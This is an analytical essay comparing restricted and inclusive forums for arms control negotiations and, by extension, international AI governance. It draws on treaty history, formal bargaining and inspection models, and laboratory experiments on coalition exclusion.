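# Restricted and inclusive negotiating forums in arms control and AI governance

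## The choice between a restricted and an inclusive forum

Arms control is the limitation of weapons, or of their use, by agreement between states. Before governments can negotiate a limit, they must decide who will take part, and their choices have varied widely. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of their nuclear ceilings between themselves. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two military alliances of Cold War Europe, negotiated over troops as blocs. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. All 191 of its parties may attend the conference that reviews it every five years. Governments that want rules for advanced AI now face the same choice. A few states host the companies that build the most capable systems, but those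 systems may affect everyone.

A restricted forum admits only some states, chosen by invitation, alliance membership or capability. An inclusive forum is open to every state, or to every party to a near-universal treaty. Diplomats call talks "minilateral" when they involve the smallest group of states thought able to solve a problem. A restricted forum need not be small. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing body in Geneva for multilateral arms negotiations, has 65 members, about a third as many as the United Nations.

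### Six settings

The founders of a forum choose more than its membership. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treated membership and control as separate features of an institution, because a body can admit everyone and still give some members far more influence. The International Monetary Fund, for example, gives larger economies more votes. For a negotiation, it helps to separate six choices, and the rules of procedure of the Conference on Disarmament (2022) cover all of them.

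| Setting | Choice made in the Conference on Disarmament |
|---|---|
| Who sits | The nuclear-weapon states and 60 others |
| Who decides | Members only, as equals; other states have reserved seats at plenary meetings and may submit papers |
| By what rule | Consensus |
| What stays secret | Plenary meetings are public unless members decide otherwise; working groups meet informally |
| What outsiders learn | Records of public plenaries, normally within two weeks; a communiqué after a private meeting, if members agree to issue one; an annual report to the UN General Assembly |
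| Who may join later | Members review the membership "at regular intervals" |

The Conference on Disarmament began with 40 members, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Joining a forum is different from joining a treaty negotiated there. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, then opened it to all other states. This is one form of multilateralisation, in which a few states agree on a text and then take it to a wider body for amendment, adoption or accession. A state offered a finished treaty can only accept or reject its terms, while a state in a body with the power to amend can still change them.

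A forum's membership does not determine how secret its talks are, though the two are easy to confuse. Reaching Critical Will, a civil-society group that follows UN disarmament meetings, reported that the Conference on Disarmament sent most agenda items to committees that met in private. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was negotiated there, and Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, notes that the talks took place largely behind closed doors. A forum of all states could also meet in private. Two states, meanwhile, can make their agreements public. In the early 1990s Washington and Moscow cut their short-range nuclear weapons through coordinated public declarations, which their diplomats had worked out beforehand.

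A seat in a wide forum does not guarantee a part in the drafting. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and found that small groups do most of the work even in multilateral talks. The chair often picks their members. Major powers are always invited to the late-night sessions, and so are the delegations that speak up, which tend to have more staff and money.

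Members of a forum can also negotiate over what outsiders may see. UN Geneva (2015) reports that the Mexican president of the Conference on Disarmament proposed a weaker plan for civil-society participation than he favoured, hoping that other members would accept it. He needed the agreement of every member because the Conference decides by consensus.

### The consensus rule

Under the consensus rule, any participant can block the outcome by objecting. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, distinguish consensus from unanimity. Consensus requires only that nobody formally objects, so a state that dislikes much of a text can still let it through and record its reservations. It can also "dissociate" itself from particular passages, as the United States did in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on digital security.

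Supporters of the consensus rule argue that disarmament affects a state's survival, and that a government will not carry out limits that others imposed on it. Critics object that the rule gives every participant a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, has held no substantive negotiation for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that a lone objector can give cover to others who share its view but would rather not say so.

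The rule does not explain the deadlock by itself, because the same Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under it in 1992. According to Bennett's interviewees, a state with an objection usually sought support from other states before blocking anything until the 1990s, when states became willing to block alone, often to extract concessions on an unrelated matter. If they are right, the rule had worked because states were reluctant to block alone.

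Consensus is not specific to either kind of forum. The NPT review conferences are inclusive, and their rules allow a vote. After a 48-hour pause, and once the president judges that efforts at consensus have failed, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a decision, provided they include a majority of the states taking part. No review conference has adopted a decision this way, because most parties think a voted outcome would carry little political weight. The 2026 conference went through four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, and closed on 22 May as the third in a row to fail to reach agreement. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), blamed both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

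When states adopt a treaty by vote, the most important governments can ignore it. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In 2017 a UN conference in which no nuclear-weapon state took part adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1.

### What makes a negotiation sensitive

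States guard information that would make them more vulnerable if rivals learned it. In arms control, this means force data (how many weapons a state has, and where), weapon designs, and verification methods, since a rival who knows how inspectors look for cheating also knows what to hide. This secrecy causes the most difficulty in force-level negotiations, which set numerical limits on troops, weapons or other military capacity, because the parties can hardly agree on limits without some idea of what each side has.

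Some information about AI is similarly sensitive. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers also test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, such as a biological one, and a detailed report of a positive result would be useful to someone who wanted to do so. Chip counts indicate how large a model a state could train and how widely it could deploy one.

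An inspector would need much of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's large-scale AI projects. The inspecting side has to confirm that declared models were produced as claimed, that test results are genuine, that the computing at known data centres is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that, without restraint, such checks could expose the information they handle. Their remedies include security features in the chips, external monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, and interviews with staff. The staff-based methods need little preparation, but much of the hardware either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it.

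Secrets are a reason to limit who handles the data, but not necessarily who negotiates, since a wide forum could write a rule and leave inspection to a small technical body. The case for a small forum is stronger when the bargaining itself depends on secret figures. Even then, a claim of secrecy deserves some suspicion. Johnson observes that closed talks among the nuclear powers hid "mistakes and incompetence as well as militarily sensitive information".

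### Effectiveness and legitimacy

A forum may be called effective because its members agree on a text, because the parties obey it, or because the agreement has depth or breadth. Depth is the extent to which an agreement makes its parties change what they would otherwise do. An agreement has breadth if it binds the states that matter to the problem. A forum can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest.

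Diplomats and journalists watch for the text, which is perhaps the least informative of the four. The 1985 NPT review adopted a final document by recording in it that the parties disagreed about a nuclear test ban. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* recounts that one scholar called the result a "bogus consensus". Only the 2000 review produced a comprehensive, fully negotiated document. In *The False Binary* (2026), BASIC likewise warned against equating a consensus document with progress. The lack of one does not mean the treaty has failed either, since it remained in force after the 2026 review ended without consensus.

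Compliance with a treaty means little unless the treaty has depth, because parties will comply perfectly with a treaty that requires nothing of them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is hard to judge on both depth and compliance. It bans a whole class of weapon for everybody, but by Johnson's account the two superpowers pushed it through after concluding that such weapons were of no military use to them. It also has no verification system, so outsiders cannot easily tell who complies.

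A forum's breadth depends on which states belong to it, so a long list of adopters can mislead. All the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, despite strong opposition from Russia and Iran during the drafting, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was only an observer at the time.

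Legitimacy is separate from all four. States can accept an outcome because of who took part and how they decided (procedural legitimacy) or because it works (performance legitimacy). Bennett's interviewees disagreed about procedural legitimacy. Some thought General Assembly votes were incidental to a treaty's success, while others, mostly from the Global South, thought them essential to its standing. An inclusive forum does not secure procedural legitimacy by itself. In 2024 Russia distanced itself from the UN's Pact for the Future, a declaration open to every member, and complained among other things that the process had left too little time to negotiate paragraph by paragraph.

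Present dissatisfaction with the NPT is largely about its results. Many states without nuclear weapons regard the treaty as a bargain in which they gave up the bomb in return for disarmament by the states that had it, and they think those states have not kept their side of it. States can also reject an agreement simply because they find it unfair. India complained in 1968 that the treaty was discriminatory, objecting more to its unequal terms than to the procedure or the results.

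### Who is non-aligned

"Non-aligned" has at least three meanings in these debates. When capitalised, it refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, an organisation that grew out of many post-colonial states' refusal to join either Cold War camp. The Movement often acts as a bloc. At the 2026 NPT review it nominated Iran as one of 35 conference vice-presidents, and the United States led a long objection on the opening day, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

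In Cold War Europe, "neutral and non-aligned" referred to states outside both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, such as Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia was the only one of these that belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement. But "non-aligned" is often used more loosely, as when Johnson lists Sweden with India and Indonesia as the non-aligned governments that led the diplomatic campaign against nuclear testing. In discussions of AI, the term increasingly describes states outside both the US-led and the China-led groupings, whatever their Cold War history.

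In choosing a forum, it is useful to define a non-aligned state as one that belongs to none of the alliances or blocs conducting the talks. Membership of the Non-Aligned Movement is a poor guide to this, since Cuba has belonged to the Movement from the beginning and was a close partner of the Soviet Union for three decades. A state can also stop being non-aligned, as Finland did when it joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden did in 2024.

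### The case for each, and the evidence

The best argument for a restricted forum starts from the fact that a limit on a weapon achieves little unless the states that possess it accept the limit. Those states can talk more frankly in a small group and, Bennett finds, move faster. A large group moves at the pace of its slowest participant and settles for what its least willing member will tolerate. Other states can join once there is something worth joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI by proposing a governing council that would begin with only the United States and China, on the ground that a small number of parties can respond quickly.

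Advocates of an inclusive forum reply that excluded states might evade or undermine the rules, as Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal note. In AI, restricted work could continue in a state outside the agreement. A small group also tends to write terms that suit itself. Many non-aligned governments had wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, but the three powers that negotiated in 1963 agreed only to a partial ban. Bennett argues that an agreement that works by stigmatizing a weapon needs the support of as many states as possible.

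The disagreement is largely about how many states could wreck an agreement from outside, and whether latecomers will accept terms they did not write. Some proposals combine the two forums. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) recommends a core track for states with advanced AI and a broader track for guests. The core members would choose the hosts and steer the series, so the guests would take part but have little control.

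Each kind of evidence on this question has limits. A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions about what states want and know, but not that real states fit those assumptions. Experiments can vary group size or exclusion while holding other things constant, but the participants are usually students or survey respondents who don't represent governments. Treaty data cover many cases, but governments choose forums to suit their problems. The main patent-producing countries, for example, moved intellectual property to the World Trade Organization for its stronger enforcement. A correlation between small forums and deep agreements may therefore reflect the problems that states bring to small forums. Treaty data also leave out talks that collapsed. Case histories can trace who conceded what and when, but their findings depend on which cases are chosen. Bennett selected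 ten treaties partly for their ratifications and compliance, which is sensible for studying success but a poor way to learn how often a method fails. Paired comparisons, in which one subject went to two forums, hold the weapon roughly constant, but states often open the second forum after the first has stalled, when they already know which governments will refuse to sign.

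## Formal models of who should be at the table

The simplest argument for a small forum is that consensus becomes less likely as more states join. If a group decides by consensus and each state independently accepts a proposed text with probability 0.95, the chance that all n states accept it is 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of states | Chance that all accept | Probability each state would need for an even chance overall |
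|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 65 (the Conference on Disarmament) | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.995 |

Five states will probably agree and 128 almost certainly will not, although the individual states are equally willing in both groups.

The calculation assumes that states decide independently, but in most diplomatic bodies they do not, often because they decide in blocs. If thirty states belong to three blocs and each bloc takes a single position, only three decisions matter, and the chance of agreement rises from 0.21 to 0.86. A common cause can have a similar effect. A war may turn twenty governments against a text at once, and all twenty may support it again when the war ends.

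Side deals also violate the assumption. When a state objects, negotiators reword a clause or offer it something on another subject, so each state's probability of accepting depends on what the others have conceded. A veto may also lead a government that would have accepted the text to hold out for concessions, and Bennett's interviewees thought this had become common since the 1990s.

It is therefore safer to treat these figures as the odds for a text that nobody may amend. Bargaining still gets harder as more states join, because any pair may need its own deal, and five states form ten pairs while thirty form 435.

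### Depth against breadth

One way to get thirty states to accept a text is to require little of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world has 100 weapons. Three states hold 30 each, and 27 others hold the remaining 10 between them. Each state has a largest percentage cut that it will accept, and under consensus the group can agree to no more than the smallest of these. Adding a state can lower that minimum but cannot raise it. If the three large holders negotiated alone, each would cut 40 per cent, removing 36 weapons in total. Among all thirty, the least willing state would accept only 10 per cent, so the agreement would remove at most 10 weapons.

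| Agreement | Weapons removed | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|
| Three states cut 40 per cent | 36 | 64 |
| Thirty states cut 10 per cent | 10 | 90 |
| Three states cut 40 per cent, the rest cut 10 per cent | 37 | 63 |

The club of three removes 26 more weapons than the wide forum, but it leaves the other 27 states free to build. Its advantage disappears if those states add 26 weapons, which would more than triple their combined stock, from 10 to 36. If they lack the industry to do that, the club is clearly better.

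In practice the club would probably fail well before the outsiders had added 26 weapons, because the three large holders would presumably abandon their limits. After the cut each of them has 18 weapons, so a single outsider could match one of them by building fewer than 20.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1998) argues that founders can soften the trade-off by controlling the order in which states join. Many multilateral organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Suppose that a fourth state in the example would prefer a cut of 15 per cent, but would rather join at 40 than stay outside. Had it been present from the start, it could have used the consensus rule to veto anything above 15. If it joins later, the 40 per cent cut is already in place, and the founders can use the same rule to veto any attempt to weaken it.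 This works only if outsiders lose something by staying out and cannot do much damage while they wait. The paper's evidence comes from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements, where a state outside is less dangerous than one that is building weapons.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member takes on the same obligation, and that it disappears if members may accept different ones. The last row of the table gives an example in which the three large holders cut 40 per cent and the others cut 10. This agreement binds everyone and removes more weapons than either alternative. The three should not object, since they were willing to cut 40 per cent when the others cut nothing.

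Some rules, however, cannot be set at different levels for different members. A ban on nuclear tests would mean little if some members could keep testing. Unequal obligations also need a justification that the parties accept, and India complained in 1968 that the NPT's terms were unequal. Gilligan's point is still strong for negotiations over force levels, where limits can differ from state to state.

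### When exclusion helps

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal asked more generally when founders should restrict membership, and offered three conjectures. Membership should be narrower when enforcement is difficult, meaning members are strongly tempted to cheat, because a state that fears losing its place has a reason to comply. It should also be narrower when states are unsure of one another's intentions, because strict entry conditions deter states that do not intend to cooperate. It should be wider when states disagree sharply about how to divide the burdens and gains, because a larger group allows more trades.

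These are conjectures drawn from earlier work on cooperation, not results of a single solved model, and each holds everything else constant. In arms control the three problems usually occur together: rivals are tempted to cheat, doubt each other's intentions and quarrel over ratios. Two of the conjectures then favour a small forum and one favours a large one, with no way to tell which should prevail.

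The conjecture about enforcement also assumes that members can withhold the agreement's benefits from a member that cheats. Members of a trade pact can do this by raising tariffs, but parties to a nuclear agreement cannot exclude one country from the benefit of a lower risk of nuclear war.

### Buying states into a treaty

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, disputes the conjecture that disagreement over costs and gains calls for wide membership. He models the NPT as a purchase in which the nuclear powers, treated as a single player, are the buyer, and the other states are sellers that give up the option of building a bomb.

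Each seller has one local rival, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed. Let z stand for the intensity of the rivalry, which is what a state gains by being the only one armed and loses by being the only one unarmed. Let c be the cost of a weapons programme. The buyers offer a reward a for joining, and threaten a penalty d for staying out. A state will join if

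a ≥ z − c − d.

A state must therefore be offered more for its consent when its rivalry is stronger, and less when the bomb is expensive or the penalty for staying out is heavy. Those making the offer must also threaten a separate penalty for cheating, which has to be larger the more often cheating goes undetected.

A treaty offers everyone the same terms, so it must be generous enough for the most reluctant state it is meant to attract. Every other signatory then receives more than it needed. Individual deals avoid this overpayment, but the buyers have to negotiate each one. As an invented example, suppose ten states require rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each negotiation costs 2. A treaty for the first three states costs 11 (three rewards of 3, plus one negotiation), while three separate deals cost 12. For all ten states, a treaty costs 102 and separate deals cost 75. A treaty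 for the first three combined with separate deals for the rest costs slightly less, at 74. If the buyers value each state's renunciation at 10, they will not bid for the last two, which would cost 11 and 12.

Verdier derives a solution of this kind, in which states with low compliance costs join on the treaty's terms alone, states with intermediate costs also need individual inducements, and the buyers exclude and penalise states with high costs. He puts Mexico, Senegal and Sweden among the states for which the treaty was enough. South Korea needed more. When it planned to buy a plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

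Verdier then tested the argument on when, if ever, 157 countries ratified the treaty. Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than otherwise similar countries. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent. Richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to ratify. Members of the Rio Pact, which ties Latin American states to the United States, were also slower despite their guarantee, and he has no ready explanation for this.

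There was weaker evidence that states ratified faster once their neighbours had done so. If so, this counts against the depth example above, which assumed that a state's largest acceptable cut is fixed. A government may accept much deeper limits when its neighbour is bound by them too, so adding the neighbour could make an agreement deeper.

One of Verdier's tests is less convincing. Ratifications ran at about half their usual rate from 1977 to 1991, when the countries that exported nuclear technology were divided and international inspection was weak. Verdier counts this in favour of the model, because states lost less by staying out. But his model also implies that when penalties are harder to impose, the nuclear powers should try to win over more states, so that fewer are left to punish. The slowdown fits the model only if the nuclear powers failed to improve their offers, which Verdier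 says was the case.

The larger difficulty is that Verdier explains who signs a treaty, not who negotiates it. India could have joined the NPT at any time. It was "excluded" only in the sense that the nuclear powers would not meet its condition for joining, which was that they disarm. Verdier adds that disarming would have weakened the guarantees that kept other states in the treaty. States in his model also care only about the terms, so they place no value on having been consulted.

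The model suggests why non-aligned states are a problem for a small group of founders. The founders' best inducement was a defence guarantee, and a state that accepts one from a superpower is no longer non-aligned. The founders therefore had less to offer such states outside the treaty, so the treaty's wording mattered more.

### What inspectors learn

Verdier takes the quality of inspection as given. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states do not allow as much inspection as an agreement needs. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and another can respond with force, its own arms build-up, or a deal that rewards restraint. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, the second must rely on its own satellites and spies.

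For a deal to hold, the state that might arm must expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, compared with no deal. G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The bracket on the left is the total chance that the cheating is discovered, since success also reveals the programme.

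With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 20, G = 60 and k = 2, the right-hand side is 10, so cheating must be discovered at least half the time. This requires τ to be at least 0.375. If G, the prize for cheating, rises to 90, τ must be at least 0.75. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum level of openness, because inspectors looking for banned weapons will learn other things, such as where a base is badly defended. Beyond that level, the monitoring state would know enough to prefer an attack or an arms race to the deal, so the monitored state will not open itself that far. If the maximum in the example is 0.6, a deal is possible when the prize is 60 but not when it is 90. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

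Coe and Vaynman also prove that without the trade-off a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state could allow more inspections until cheating was hopeless and lose nothing by it. The fear of cheating therefore cannot explain arms races by itself. Something must also stop states from allowing the inspections that would remove that fear. In an online appendix, they show that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

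The historical cases support the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspection, which Britain refused. Its ministers feared that inspectors would find how low the country's stocks had fallen.

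Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a more extreme case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and inspections thorough enough to satisfy it would also have shown how to reach him.

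In two Cold War cases, a deal followed once verification became less intrusive. Talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, satellites had improved enough for the two sides to agree on limits that could be checked without inspectors. In the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory, and the two sides settled on narrower ones. The American plan covered a single production plant, where a sensor could detect a banned missile leaving without revealing the design of other missiles.

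Using inflation-adjusted data from the National Military Capabilities dataset, Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of the cases, not how much arming the trade-off caused. They claim only that a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each setting.

The severity of the trade-off also depends partly on how leaders judge it. By their account, Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The leaders' judgement of the secrets had changed at least as much as the secrets themselves.

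The model has only two states, so drawing conclusions about membership requires the further assumption that every member of a forum receives the inspection reports. The inspections must then be thorough enough to satisfy the most sceptical member, and discreet enough that the most dangerous member learns nothing useful. Adding a state can narrow the range between these limits but cannot widen it. States may also worry about what inspections reveal to friendly states. Britain had promised to protect France against Germany, and it was especially anxious that inspectors would reveal British weakness to France, because this would have shown that the promise was worth little.

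A wide forum can avoid this problem if an independent body inspects each state and reports only whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, every party must trust the inspectors, and the United States reportedly penetrated the UN commission that inspected Iraq.

### Bargaining in private

Governments may also want privacy because their own publics are watching. *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (Stasavage 2004) models negotiators whose constituents at home are unsure whether the negotiators share their interests. In public talks, a negotiator can prove loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would serve the constituents better. Private talks remove this incentive because the constituents see only the outcome.

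In a hypothetical example, a negotiator values an agreement at 10, and an excessive demand lowers the chance of agreement from 0.8 to 0.5. The demand therefore reduces the expected value of negotiating from 8 to 5. If a reputation for toughness is worth 4, the negotiator will make the demand in public but not in private. When both sides reason this way, the talks may collapse although both wanted them to succeed.

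In the same model, privacy also makes it harder for constituents to tell when their negotiator is serving some other interest. The case for private talks is therefore strongest when the public has good reason to trust its negotiators. That condition is a problem for arms control, where officials who handle secret figures may have failures of their own to hide.

Closed-door talks are also more likely to leak in a large forum. Delegates may posture for one another as well as for the public, and a bloc leader who wants to keep the support of forty other governments still has them as an audience in a closed session.

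### Three arguments for clubs

Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, treats small numbers and closed doors as parts of a single argument that small groups bargain more efficiently. He finds two other arguments in proposals for climate clubs, which range in size from two members to about twenty. A club can create benefits only for its members, and it can make a wider regime more legitimate to the great powers by giving them a recognised role. He has doubts about each of these arguments.

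Advocates of smaller forums cite the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference as evidence that they are more efficient. Two weeks of negotiation among all the parties failed to produce a treaty, but a few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short accord. Falkner replies that they succeeded because they avoided the hardest question, how to divide the cuts in emissions. Negotiating in a smaller group does not help much if its members mainly want to avoid paying for cuts.

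Advocates also cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began with 23 members in the 1940s. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 161 by 2015. Falkner thinks the comparison is misleading because members gained from each trade deal fairly soon, while climate talks mostly distribute costs. Arms control between two rivals is closer to trade, because each gains directly when the other disarms and can rearm if the other cheats. Falkner's objection applies more strongly when a weapon threatens everyone and the states that hold it see little gain in giving it up.

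Nobody can be excluded from a stable climate, so a climate club must offer its members other benefits, such as finance or technology, or punish countries that stay outside. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a tariff on imports from non-members, and calculated that 2 per cent might be enough. Falkner expects the targeted countries to fight back, as the United States, China and India did when the European Union tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions successfully, but all the major economies had agreed to be bound by it. The nuclear powers were better placed than a climate club because they controlled fuel and technology that other states wanted.

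Falkner concludes that clubs work best among states that already want the same thing and can do little to win over a reluctant great power. This is discouraging for arms control, because a coalition of willing states may include none that possess the weapon, as happened at the conference that adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017.

On legitimacy, Falkner examines the political scientist Robyn Eckersley's proposal for a Climate Council of eight to 23 members, made up of the states most able to act, those most responsible for emissions and those most vulnerable to warming. The council would negotiate a text and then submit it to all the parties to the UN climate convention. Falkner objects that including the vulnerable states would bring the wide forum's disputes into the small one, while excluding them would make the result harder for other governments to accept. He also doubts that the great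 powers want a privileged seat, because they mostly want freedom to set their own targets, which a wide forum can give them just as well.

The Paris Agreement, which the full conference adopted five months after Falkner's paper appeared, lets each state set its own emissions target. The United States and China had announced theirs together in November 2014, after nine months of bilateral talks. Falkner regarded their joint announcement as the kind of help a small forum can realistically give a large one.

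## Laboratory and survey experiments on group size, exclusion and legitimacy

Formal models rest on assumptions about how people bargain. Experimenters can test some of these assumptions by paying subjects to play games in which a few people divide a sum of money or decide how much to pay into a common fund. The experimenter changes one rule at a time. The stakes are small, and none of the games described here involves weapons or AI. Surveys cover whether people with no seat in a forum accept its decisions, which the games mostly leave out.

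### Leaving out the third player

Okada and Riedl (1999), in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, put subjects in groups of three. One member, the proposer, could offer to divide a sum of money among all three, or a smaller sum with just one of the others, leaving the third with nothing. If a player rejected the offer, the game ended and everyone got zero. The smaller sum was between 6.7 and 30 per cent below the full sum, depending on the treatment.

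A large majority of proposers chose the pair, which excludes one of the three players. Between one-sixth and almost one-third of the subjects were left out, depending on the treatment. Since one-third is the highest figure possible, nearly every group in the treatment with the most exclusion must have left someone out. The proposers' choices wasted between 5 and 20 per cent of the money.

Arithmetic explains much of this exclusion. If all three members divide 100 equally, each gets about 33. Even the pair that loses the most, 30 per cent, still has 70 to divide, which gives each member slightly more, at 35. The proposer also risks rejection, because subjects often turn down an offer they consider unfair even when refusing costs them money, and it costs more to give two partners a decent share than one. Okada and Riedl attribute the exclusion to this mixture of selfishness and fear of rejection.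 In the version published in 2005, they add that pairs were the usual outcome when the sum available to a pair was relatively high.

In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) let players make counter-offers. This resembles diplomacy more closely than a take-it-or-leave-it offer does, because a government that dislikes a proposal can make another. The 108 participants played 20 rounds in groups of three, which the experimenters reshuffled after every round. In one treatment, the player left out of a pair received nothing. In the other, every player received an extra 100 points regardless of the outcome, so the player left out received 100.

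| | Outsider gets 0 | Outsider gets 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for three players to divide | 300 | 600 |
| Points for two players to divide | 260 | 460 |
| Opening offers that proposed a pair | 73% | 88% |
| Opening offers of a pair that were rejected | 22% | 17% |
| Opening offers to all three that were rejected | 38% | 65% |
| Rounds that ended with a pair | 78% | 95% |

Despite counter-offers, over 86 per cent of the 720 rounds ended with a deal between two players that excluded the third, and exclusion became more common as players gained experience. In the treatment that left the outsider with nothing, most groups included everyone in the first round, but most excluded someone by the second.

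Exclusion was also more common when the excluded player had a fallback. Funaki and colleagues suggest that the other players then felt less guilty about excluding them. Governments probably feel less guilt than laboratory subjects do, but they may reason similarly when they offer observer status or briefings to states they would rather not admit.

Nearly all of these pairs earned less than they could have. Two players who split 260 points equally get 130 each, but if they had taken 140 each from the full 300 and given the third player the remaining 20, all three would have been better off. Funaki and colleagues suppose that players passed up these gains because a three-way deal takes more time and discussion. Equal division was the most common split within pairs and became more common over time, so the players were evidently capable of fairness, but they did not extend it to the excluded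 player.

In these games, any of the three players could be left out, whereas diplomats usually know in advance who is likely to be excluded because some states are allies. Tremewan, in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, created group identities in the laboratory so that two of the three players shared one and the third did not. When a player could decide alone how to divide the money, members of the majority gave the minority player less than they gave each other. The minority player also seemed to have less bargaining power. Of these games, this one is closest to the position of a non-aligned state facing two allies. The bias appeared even though the experimenter had created the groups, which lacked the long history and shared interests of an alliance.

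### Expulsion as a threat

A forum can also use exclusion to discipline its existing members. Experimenters study this with a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to pay into a common fund. Suppose four players have 10 each, and the experimenter doubles the fund and shares it equally among them. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 20. If one player keeps the 10 while the others pay in everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. Each player therefore has an incentive to hold back, although the group as a whole earns the most when everyone pays in everything.

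In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let group members vote to expel one another. Contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent of endowments, and the groups earned significantly more than groups without the vote. According to the 2004 working paper, the groups expelled only the lowest contributors, which is reassuring because players could have used the vote to settle scores.

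Contributions fell exceptionally sharply in the last period, when no vote remained. The threat of exclusion had evidently changed what many players did without making them willing contributors. For a government judging a rival's intentions, good behaviour under threat is therefore weak evidence of how the rival will act once the treaty is about to expire or the benefits of membership no longer matter to it.

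Experiments have also varied the timing of the threat. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players had 15 rounds but could vote to remove others only after the fifth. One version added a vote after the tenth round on punishing the remaining players, which raised contributions before that vote. A forum that reviews its members' conduct at long intervals might likewise need another penalty between reviews.

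These results support Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal's conjecture that restricted membership helps when members are tempted to cheat. But players in the game could withhold the fund from anyone they expelled, and some benefits of arms control cannot be withheld from outsiders. A majority could also expel a player, whereas a state could veto its own expulsion from a forum that works by consensus. The NPT has no expulsion clause, though states can withdraw.

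Expulsion makes a group smaller, which is a drawback if the problem needs many members. *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods provision* (Charness and Yang, 2014) examined whether groups could use exclusion and still grow. Players could leave their group or vote to exclude a member, and two groups could merge if both agreed. Larger groups were more productive, up to a limit in one treatment. The average contribution rate was very high, which Charness and Yang attribute to these economies of scale together with players' awareness that bad behaviour would lead to exclusion.

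This gives some support to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that an institution should begin with a few committed members and expand. It is weaker support for their advice to settle the terms before others join, because each merger needed the consent of both groups. The experimental design also made growth profitable. In talks on force levels, a newcomer adds little if it has few weapons and no means of building more, but it may add a great deal if it could rearm quickly.

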